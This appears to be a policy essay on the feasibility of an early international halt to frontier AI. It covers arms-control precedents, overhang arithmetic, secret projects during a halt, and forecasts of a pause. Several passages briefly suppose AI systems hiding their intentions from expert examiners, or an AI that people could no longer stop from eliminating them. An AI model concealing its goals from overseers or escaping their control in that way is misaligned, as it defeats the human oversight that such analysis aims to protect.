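The ban on biological weapons has only partly worked. The United States gave them up in 1969, partly because it thought they were of limited use on the battlefield. It also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and went on developing them in secret. The treaty still did some good, since no country now admits to having a biological weapons programme, but it couldn't stop a determined government from cheating for years.

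Timing still matters within each group. Gene splicing would have been much harder to pause in 1985, when companies were selling products made with it. France, Germany and Italy turned against the balloon ban only after they had made progress with aircraft. But acting early didn't save that ban, and early efforts to ban autonomous weapons haven't produced one.

### What larger surveys find, and why their counts mislead

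Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Of the 41 whose results are known, 29 at least partly succeeded, 6 failed, and 6 were short-lived or collapsed later. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a weapon's military value matters most to whether a ban succeeds, ahead of how horrible people find the weapon. Bans also do better when the rule is simple, few countries need to agree, and each can see whether the others are complying.

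A success rate of about 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because the list leaves out all the weapons that nobody seriously tried to control. Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control is the exception rather than the rule. Some of the successes also required countries to give up very little, such as keeping weapons off the Moon, which is easier than giving up submarines.

AI Impacts looks for "resisted technological temptations", cases in which someone passed up a large benefit because of risks or ethical objections. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, covers three cases in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The researchers estimate that not using such trials for Covid vaccines led to between 100,000 and a million additional deaths. When they last updated the list in 2023, they had eleven more candidates left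 to investigate.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* begins with a search for cases that look like successful restraint. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint fails. AI Impacts doubts whether all the temptations were as strong as they look. Much of the value of nuclear power and faster vaccines would have gone to the public, so no company could have collected most of it, whereas AI companies can charge their customers directly.

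The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many still need closer study. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. Most of the roughly 30 to 40 countries that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up, but people remember the countries that went ahead.

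Technologies abandoned early often leave little behind except a note in an archive, so historians can miss many of the successful early attempts to stop a technology. Suppose people try to stop 100 technologies early and succeed with 50, and try to stop another 100 late and succeed with 20. If historians find only one in five of the early successes but all the other cases, they will count 10 successes among 60 early attempts. That is a 17% success rate, compared with 20% for late attempts, so they will wrongly conclude that waiting works slightly better.

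Other mistakes can make restraint look more common than it was. A historian may credit caution when a technology disappeared because it was too expensive or didn't work. Maas's examples include electric cars, which lost to petrol cars in the early 20th century partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine. Poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

When people stop a technology early, nobody finds out how valuable it would have been, and better archives can't fix that. The early successes may therefore mostly involve technologies that weren't worth much. There are too few well-studied cases for historians to separate the effect of acting early from the effect of giving up little. History therefore gives only modest support to the claim that early restriction is easier, and it would be a mistake to turn these counts into a probability for AI.

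### Where frontier AI falls

In the early 2010s, frontier AI was much closer to geoengineering. University scientists did much of the leading AI research, few companies made money from it, and no army relied on it. Today frontier AI is closer to aircraft in 1907, because a country that stopped alone would risk falling behind in hacking and in defending against it. An essay from the Hoover Institution says that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. AI may not have reached that point, but the US government already treats the best models as something to keep from rivals.

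If America stopped, China could gain a great deal by refusing to join an early halt, but most other countries would gain little.

Maas thinks past restraint was easier when a technology required a long programme with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. AI companies, by contrast, have something to sell after nearly every training run. AI Impacts adds that AI might need stricter control than earlier technologies. Each nuclear plant adds about the same risk, so stopping half of them removes about half the risk. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the world, the partial restraint applied to nuclear power wouldn't be enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once such a system existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run it.

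Scharre and Lamberth, writing just before ChatGPT appeared, thought a general pledge of "no AI" would be as unworkable as a pledge of "no industrialization" would have been in the 19th century. But they saw some promise in controlling advanced chips.

Limits on battleships are an encouraging comparison because they show that rivals can restrain a weapon they all value if they stop together, though perhaps not for long. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, largely to avoid an expensive arms race, even though their navies badly wanted bigger ships. The treaty had no inspectors, perhaps because a battleship is difficult to build in secret. A big data centre is also difficult to hide. The limits lasted about 14 years, until Japan pulled out.

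Test bans resemble a frontier halt even more closely, because they let countries keep the weapons they had while making it harder to develop new ones. Heninger thinks they probably helped stop nuclear weapons from growing ever more powerful. The largest bomb ever tested exploded in 1961, and nobody built the one the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But a bomb that size had little military use, since much smaller ones could already destroy a city, whereas governments and companies can still think of many uses for better AI.

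## Whether an early halt would prevent rapid progress or only postpone it

If governments halted frontier AI development early for several years, progress might later resume from where it stopped, at its old pace. AI might instead catch up quickly to where it would have been without the halt, which would itself be a period of very rapid progress.

### How an overhang builds up

The unused potential that accumulates during a halt, or overhang, could build up like this:

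1. Governments stop large training runs for two years, but chipmakers keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods.
2. Companies can't use the new chips and methods to train a stronger model, so the best model stays the same.
3. The halt ends, and companies use two years' worth of both at once.

If each year the compute available for training grows by a factor of c and better software cuts the compute needed by a factor of a, the possible jump after n years is (c × a)<sup>n</sup>.

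Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and Bengio and colleagues both put the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year. Software progress is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, counting better data as well as better algorithms, but anything from 2 to 50 times is plausible. At those rates, a two-year halt that stops only training runs leaves room for a jump of (5 × 10)<sup>2</sup>, or 2,500 times. A more cautious calculation uses 2.5 for compute, the annual growth in sales of AI computing power, and an older estimate of 3 for software.

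| What stops for two years | Possible jump at recent rates (5 and 10) | Possible jump at cautious rates (2.5 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 2,500 times | 56 times |
| Training runs and software research | 25 times | 6 times |
| Training runs and growth in chips | 100 times | 9 times |
| All three | None | None |

A halt therefore has to cover chips and research as well as training if it is to leave no overhang.

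A 2,500-fold jump is two years' progress at recent rates, so AI would end up no more advanced than if nobody had stopped it. The danger is how fast it would get there. If AI returned to its old trend six months after a two-year halt ended, it would make two and a half years' progress in half a year, five times the usual pace. If the return took two years, the pace would only double.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that AI capabilities jump only if the halt ends suddenly or somebody evades it. If a ceiling on compute rose a little each year, developers would use up the overhang gradually. But a halt could end suddenly if it had a fixed expiry date, if a court struck it down, or if a rival's breakthrough frightened the government into dropping it.

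Regulators could also direct the extra compute into safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a laboratory's compute quadruples every year. If the laboratory starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow its original path at the original speed, and it can use the rest to make its models safer. It would have little commercial reason to do this, so some of the restrictions would have to stay in place after the halt.

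### Why AI might not catch up

*Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay drafted in 2023, argues that a ban on large training runs would reduce investment in chips, research and new staff, so the overhang would grow more slowly than the table assumes. One reader disagreed and estimated that a three-year pause would leave room for a roughly 32,000-fold jump. He pointed out that chipmakers have other customers and that people would still want chips to run existing models.

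A training ban would hurt chipmakers, but most of the demand for their chips would probably survive. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

Companies also need practice. AI Impacts expects a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations to go better if the company did one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier. A company that skipped several sizes at once would probably waste some of its compute on mistakes.

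The jump may also be smaller because the gains from better software may depend on bigger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small experiments of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times as efficient in experiments 30 times that size. If most improvements work like this, researchers who can't train anything bigger will gain much less from them.

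*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can do also grows half as fast. In one illustration, slower compute growth delays AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. Extended to the case where compute stops growing, the model implies that software progress would eventually dwindle, even without a ban on research.

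Neither result is strong enough to rely on. The comparison of designs extrapolates from experiments far smaller than a frontier training run. The forecasting model assumes that AI can't set off explosive progress by improving its own software, the scenario an early halt is supposed to guard against.

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger reports looking through several hundred graphs of technological progress and finding no good example of a technology that stopped advancing for outside reasons and then quickly caught up. The closest was the land speed record. It barely moved between 1939 and 1963, first because of the Second World War and then because private buyers couldn't get jet engines. Once they could get the engines, drivers broke the record repeatedly for two years but still didn't quite reach the old trend.

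Nuclear testing is a less reassuring precedent. The nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, but their weapons laboratories kept working. The Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history within two months. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. A halt on training runs that let research continue would closely resemble that moratorium.

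### What happens if chips pile up

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal holds back software but lets the number of chips keep growing. Inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas, and companies with plenty of compute can use safer methods that need more of it.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calls the AI chips that accumulate under Plan A "dry tinder". Under the plan, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day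 if it collapsed in 2040.

Under the plan, each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, which is similar to Carlsmith's answer. Davidson doubts that governments would do this, because they would be giving up a large part of their economies and the country that had cheated might already have copied its new model elsewhere.

Davidson leans towards freezing chip production first and letting software improve slowly. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could allow more chips, whereas few would agree to demolish data centres they had already built. But software leaks, so a secret project would benefit from each improvement. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but his point about reversing a mistake is a good reason to include chips in an early halt.

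A growing supply of chips can also shorten a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause together. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years, it would need less than 6 because it would have more chips. As the catch-up time shrinks, the leading country must pay for closer monitoring to notice and respond in time. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months.

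Those dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan presents them only as an example. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, and it gives governments another reason to stop the growth in chips.

### Why a temporary halt might never end

Matthew Barnett, who called the arguments for an AI catastrophe abstract, worried in 2023 that a temporary halt would tend to become indefinite. Many people who fear AI think it could hide its intentions even from experts who examine it closely. If so, nobody could prove that a new system was safe. Barnett doubted that developers could meet that standard of proof in six months, and thought they might need decades or longer.

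He thought an overhang would make governments still more reluctant to restart, since they would expect a sudden jump in capabilities. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then made it part of a plan to close all its reactors. Heninger adds that the coalition that won a halt would still exist when the halt was due to expire, while the industry that opposed it would have less money.

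Barnett meant this as a warning, but it weakens the overhang objection, which assumes that the halt will end and AI will then leap ahead. An indefinite halt would prevent rapid progress for as long as governments could enforce it.

He didn't think they could do so for more than a few decades without extreme measures. Like Shulman, he expected that countries that refused to join would gain too much to be easily stopped, and he compared them to tax havens, which governments would like to get rid of but can't. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he expected training to keep getting cheaper. He thought human-level AI might eventually need only about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made computing about ten times as expensive, better hardware might cancel the increase within a decade. He concluded that a very long halt would probably require something like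 a world government, with intrusive surveillance and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

That is a serious objection to a permanent halt, but a much weaker one to a halt of five or ten years. His estimate also assumes that hardware keeps improving, and a ban on new chip factories would slow that improvement.

A halt could also end without proof that AI is safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes lifting one when humanity has "justified confidence" that AI development won't cause a catastrophe, a standard that is lower than proof but vague. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith would keep waiting only while the reduction in danger from another year of delay outweighed the delay's downsides. He also prefers restrictions that apply again at each new level of capability to a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Such restrictions could slow AI development permanently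 without ending it.

### Secret projects during a halt

*AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Carlsmith's method for estimating how soon a secret project could catch up gives a sense of how much this matters.

According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret project under that plan would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. If software improved threefold a year, the project would need about three years to match the models those companies had when they stopped. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would need about 18 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the rate might be 60-fold a year for matching a model that already exists. At that rate, the project would need 10 months.

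All three figures are probably too low. Companies that catch up today can read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and use their latest models to produce training data. During a halt, a secret project could still learn from the old models, but nobody ahead of it would be making new discoveries to copy. Even after matching the old frontier, the project would need further advances to start an intelligence explosion, and it would have to make them with very few chips.

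*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake the official ones, or be on course to, within ten years. He is more worried that the deal would collapse or badly weaken, which a colleague puts at about 50% over the same period. If that risk is the same every year, a two-year deal has about an 87% chance of surviving intact and a twenty-year deal about 25%.

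These are guesses about one elaborate plan, but they suggest that designers of a halt should worry at least as much about a government openly withdrawing from it as about a hidden data centre.

### How much existing models could still change

People would keep finding uses for today's AI during a halt, since most US businesses don't use it yet. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Two more years at that rate would make today's best performance 25 to 100 times cheaper. But part of the fall comes from training smaller, more efficient models, which a strict halt might forbid.

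Suppose existing models eventually save a quarter of the time people spend on half of all work. The same workers could then produce about 14% more. Spread over ten years, that would add roughly 1.3 percentage points a year to economic growth, which would be a big improvement for a rich country but nowhere near explosive growth.

A much more optimistic assumption doesn't change the conclusion. If existing models doubled the economy's total output over ten years, they would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth. Growth of 30% a year for ten years would multiply output nearly fourteenfold. It is hard to see how today's models could do that, since each task they take over raises output only once.

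Robots are the main reason to think economic growth could still be rapid after a halt. Some optimists think it could exceed 5% a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, because engineers could still put existing models into machines that do physical work. But developers train robots partly in computer simulations, which run on the same chips as other AI, so a halt that froze chip production would slow progress in robotics too.

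Existing models could also speed up AI research, since OpenAI's agents already do some of it. If a halt stopped only large training runs, companies could have thousands of agents work on better algorithms while they waited. The software part of the overhang could then grow faster than it does now. A ban on capability research would have to cover research by AI agents as well as by people.

### Which halts would work

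The likely result depends on what a halt covers and how long it lasts:

| What stops | About two years | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Training in one country | A short delay, until rivals catch up | Rivals take the lead, and rapid progress starts elsewhere |
| Training everywhere | A delay of up to two years, then perhaps a jump | A longer delay, with the greatest risk of an abrupt end |
| Training and growth in chips everywhere | A delay of about two years and a smaller jump | A long delay, until better software lets small projects succeed |
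| Training, growth in chips and research everywhere | A delay of at least two years, with little or no jump | No rapid progress for as long as governments enforce it |

A freeze on chips delays AI even after the halt ends because, according to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A ban on research has a similar effect if experienced researchers move to other careers.

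A two-year halt would not prevent rapid progress by itself, but it could help if governments used the time to set lasting limits on how fast AI may advance. Hospitals and schools could also use the time to catch up with the AI that already exists, and governments could prepare for lost jobs and new weapons. Such adaptation would make a later period of rapid progress less dangerous without slowing it.

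A short ban on training runs alone is the simplest kind of halt and restricts chipmakers and researchers the least, but it is also the most likely to end in a jump in AI capabilities.

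## How likely an early halt is, and how to estimate it

Published probabilities for some kind of AI pause or moratorium range from 2.5% to 93%. Most of the spread comes from people forecasting different events, few of which are binding halts.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by at least ten years compared with a free market. A two-year halt that ended on schedule wouldn't count, but rules too strict for anyone to comply with would, even without a ban. The restrictions could also start long after AI had impressed everyone. People worried about AI had rarely asked for strict regulation before 2022 but often did by 2023, and Barnett expected the demands to grow as AI improved.

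Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century. They could still accept Barnett's estimate, because a twelve-year delay would meet his definition and leave decades for explosive growth.

### What each forecast is about

Some forecasts concern pauses by companies. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether one of the three would pause all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. In mid-2025, forecasters on the site put the chance at 2.5%. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, set a much easier test. It counts any pause that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind makes for safety reasons, whether in work on a single model or in other AI research. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a price of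 13% in early June 2026 for a pause before 2027. OpenAI's training pause in August seems to meet those terms.

Other forecasts concern what governments let companies release. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This didn't count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released both systems.

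In July, Polymarket traders gave a 44% chance that the US government would remove another major model from public access in 2026, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. They had bet only about $5,500 on the question.

The 93% also comes from Polymarket, where traders in May were betting on whether a law suspending approvals for new AI data centres would pass anywhere in the United States by the end of the year. A law in one state would be enough, even if companies could still build in the other 49.

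Forecasts of an international halt are rarer. In March 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23% for a moratorium by the end of 2033. To count, the United States, China, the European Union and Britain would all have to adopt it, or a smaller coalition would have to threaten countries that refused. The moratorium would also need real enforcement, but it wouldn't have to last. Manifold uses play money, and only a handful of people had traded, so a single trader could have raised the price considerably.

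In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI passes the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He expects that point in the late 2030s or early 2040s, so his forecast covers more than a decade. The pause he describes is also closer to a slowdown, in which inspectors watch data centres and training continues at a slow, agreed rate.

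The most recent forecast, made in December 2026 by a panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gives a 19% chance that deliberate restraint, whether voluntary or compulsory, will delay TED-AI by a year or more. TED-AI means AI that is at least as good as top human experts at almost all intellectual work. Oscar, who reports the result in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, estimates that adding the panel's forecast to the AI Futures Project's timeline moves the median arrival date back by only seven to nine months.

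Two test cases show how different these questions are, leaving their deadlines aside:

| Forecast | Probability | Would OpenAI's two-week pause count? | Would a two-year US–China halt count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2.5% | Probably not | Probably |
| Kalshi | 13% | Yes | Yes |
| Swift Centre panel | 19% | No | Probably |
| Manifold | 23% | No | Yes, if Britain and the EU joined |
| Alexander | 40% | No | Yes, if well designed |
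| Forecasting Research Institute | 50% | No | Only if it also blocked a release |
| Matthew Barnett | 10–50% | No | No |

The Swift Centre's figure is the most useful for judging a halt because it gives an upper bound. The 19% includes voluntary slowdowns and purely American rules, so anyone who accepts it should give a lower probability to a binding international halt that delays TED-AI by a year. Alexander's 40% is consistent with this because he allows more time and his pause could come after TED-AI had arrived.

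Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, which is some reason to distrust the panel. But it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the panel's forecast of a halt, because if AI improves faster than the panel expects, governments will have less time to act but probably more alarming incidents to prompt them.

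### Whether forecasts moved after September

On 12 September, within nine hours of one another, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Four weeks later, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of October, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

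In June, Kalshi's traders had put the chance that any of four companies would pause over nearly seven months at only 13%. A pause by one named company within three weeks should be much less likely, so expectations had clearly risen. The September calls were probably only part of the reason, since OpenAI had paused twice by then. Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, a month too late to count for bets on October.

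There is much less evidence that people came to expect a binding halt. The Swift Centre's 19% came after all these events and covers every kind of deliberate slowdown. Amodei, whose essay began the September calls, wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagrees with him in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiations on an international slowdown.

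### Breaking the forecast into steps

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a halt by listing what has to happen and multiplying the probabilities. The numbers below are invented, to show how the method works:

| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Political will for a halt appears before rapid AI progress begins | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The United States then stops its own companies | 0.5 | 0.7 |
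| China and the other necessary powers then join | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The halt then lasts long enough to matter | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **All four** | **3%** | **15%** |

Two people with these views would differ by a factor of five on how likely a lasting halt is, but they could think they roughly agreed because their estimates for each step differ by no more than 0.2.

In the same table, the first two steps give a 15% to 35% chance of a halt by the United States. Including the third step gives a 6% to 21% chance of an international halt that begins but may soon collapse. Manifold's question covers a similar event, and its 23% is only slightly above the higher estimate of 21%.

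The first step depends heavily on how much time is left. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down. Alexander's median for AI that could do 90% of office jobs and other knowledge work is 2034. If political will has a 10% chance of appearing each year, the chance that it appears is about 15% over 18 months and 57% over eight years. The real difference should be smaller, because faster AI progress would probably bring more alarming incidents each year.

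### How the multiplication goes wrong

Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which people often forget when they consider the steps separately. A sensible person might put the chance that China will join an American-led halt at 6%, because there will probably be no such halt to join. But the table gives the chance that China would join after the United States had stopped its own companies, and the lower estimate for that is 40%. Someone who used the unconditional chance at every step would multiply 0.3, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.03 and get less than one in 10,000, when the same beliefs imply 3%.

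A single shock can also raise every number at once. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a frightening AI disaster in time to matter:

| Step | With a shock | Without one | Average, weighted by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political will appears | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| The United States acts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Other powers join | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| The halt lasts | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| **All four** | **24%** | **0.2%** | **2%** |

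The right answer is 30% of 24% plus 70% of 0.2%, or about 7%. Multiplying the averages gives 2%, which is too low because, if political will has appeared, there has probably been a shock that makes the later steps easier too.

Alexander's forecasts show the same effect. If the United States sought a pause today, he thinks talks with China would have a 15% chance of producing a good one. Yet he thinks the chance of a good pause eventually is 40%, even though the United States would first have to want it. The 15% assumes that nothing changes except American policy. The 40% allows for a different president, growing public alarm or a "warning shot", which he defines as an AI disaster or near-disaster as frightening as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the arrival of Covid. He puts the chance of a warning shot before the point of no return at 50%. If the chance of a good pause were 15% without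 a warning shot, it would have to be 65% with one to reach 40% overall.

Other forecasters expect a shock to take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance of it coming by 2031, which implies a roughly 16% chance by 2031. The survey predates the attack on Hugging Face, so the same experts might give a higher figure now. But some events that meet this definition, such as a software error that slowly cost businesses $100 billion, wouldn't frighten anyone into a halt.

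Splitting a forecast into more steps tends to make the estimate too low, because people seldom assign a probability as high as 0.95 to a step they can imagine failing, and the small underestimates compound. A forecaster could divide the American decision into the president's approval, a vote in Congress, a court challenge and so on, until the whole plan had ten steps. If each step is given a probability of 0.8, the plan's probability is 11%. If the true probability of each step were 0.95, it would be 60%.

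A chain also describes only one route to a halt, and a fair total has to include every route. The AI Futures Project originally imagined an international deal before serious American regulation, but its August proposals suggest that it may be better to start in the United States and widen the agreement later. A president could also act without Congress, as Trump did in June.

Counting the steps is still worthwhile because the later ones are much easier to overlook than two presidents shaking hands after a disaster. Inspectors would then have to get into Chinese data centres, and the agreement would have to survive the next election.

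### An early halt and any halt

A disaster frightening enough to make governments stop AI would be a persuasive demonstration, so a halt that followed one wouldn't be early. In the example with the shock, an early halt could therefore come only from the column without a shock, which contributes about 0.2 percentage points to the total. The chance of any lasting halt before rapid progress is 7%, roughly forty times as high.

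The exact ratio depends on invented numbers, but the gap is real. The forecaster argues that the existing evidence has already persuaded many of the people who matter, and that nothing that happens now can undo that. A later halt can still gain support from shocks, elections and the fear of unemployment.

A reasonable estimate for an early halt is therefore below 1%. Under a looser standard, a halt might count as early if it began before most businesses were profiting from AI. That could still happen if a shock came in 2027 and governments moved unusually fast, so the chance might be 1% or 2%.

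About 5% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance of a binding international halt that starts before rapid progress and delays it by several years. The lower estimate of 3% gives too little weight to shocks, while the 7% assumes a fairly generous chance of one. Trump's opposition and the short time left are both reasons to keep the estimate low. A careful person could defend anything from 2% to 15%, but a much higher figure would be hard to reconcile with the Swift Centre's 19% for any kind of deliberate delay. A halt by the United States alone is more likely because no other government has to agree.

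### What should change the estimate

Jurkovic thinks Congress or the Trump administration might respond to an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Without such an incident, he sees more hope in persuading the companies or California, which could pass a law or issue an executive order.

Less obvious signs may come from the companies' own reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable falls from 64% to 19%. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027, which would slow AI development rather than halt it, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

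| Event | Effect on the chance of a lasting halt |
|---|---|
| An AI system acting on its own does far more harm than in July | Up a lot, because it makes every step likelier |
| Foreign hackers use AI to do the same amount of harm | Unclear, because politicians may want better AI for defence |
| The United States and China start negotiating limits on training, with inspections | Up a lot |
| They agree only on more hotlines and principles | Almost none |
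| California orders companies to pause | Up, mainly for an American halt |
| A leading presidential candidate campaigns for a halt | Up, if there is still time after the 2028 election |
| Companies publish audited figures showing a shift away from capability research | Up slightly |
| The US government pays for the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* requested | Up slightly |
| Most businesses begin to profit from AI | Down, because more of them would oppose a halt |
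| China makes advanced AI chips in large numbers | Down, because inspectors could no longer rely on a few foreign suppliers' records |
| AI takes over most AI research before talks begin | Down, because little time would remain |

If AI progress stalled, a halt would become less likely in any given year, but governments would have more years to arrange one. A stall would also make a halt less necessary.

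Some of these signs could appear soon, at this month's meeting between Trump and Xi or in Anthropic's coming policy on the pace of development. A promise in that policy to stop at a stated level of danger, whatever competitors do, would be one such sign. Another pause of a few weeks, or another poll in which two-thirds of Americans want AI to slow down, should barely change the estimate, because forecasters already know that both can happen without a halt.

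How much an event should change the estimate depends on how much likelier the event is in a world heading for a halt than in one that isn't. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. If serious US–China talks on inspections were four times as likely in a world heading for a halt, the odds would become 4 to 19, a chance of about 17%. A bad incident would probably produce polls showing public fear, Senate hearings and statements from chief executives within two weeks. Treating each of those as fresh evidence would count the same incident several times and make a halt look far more likely than it was.
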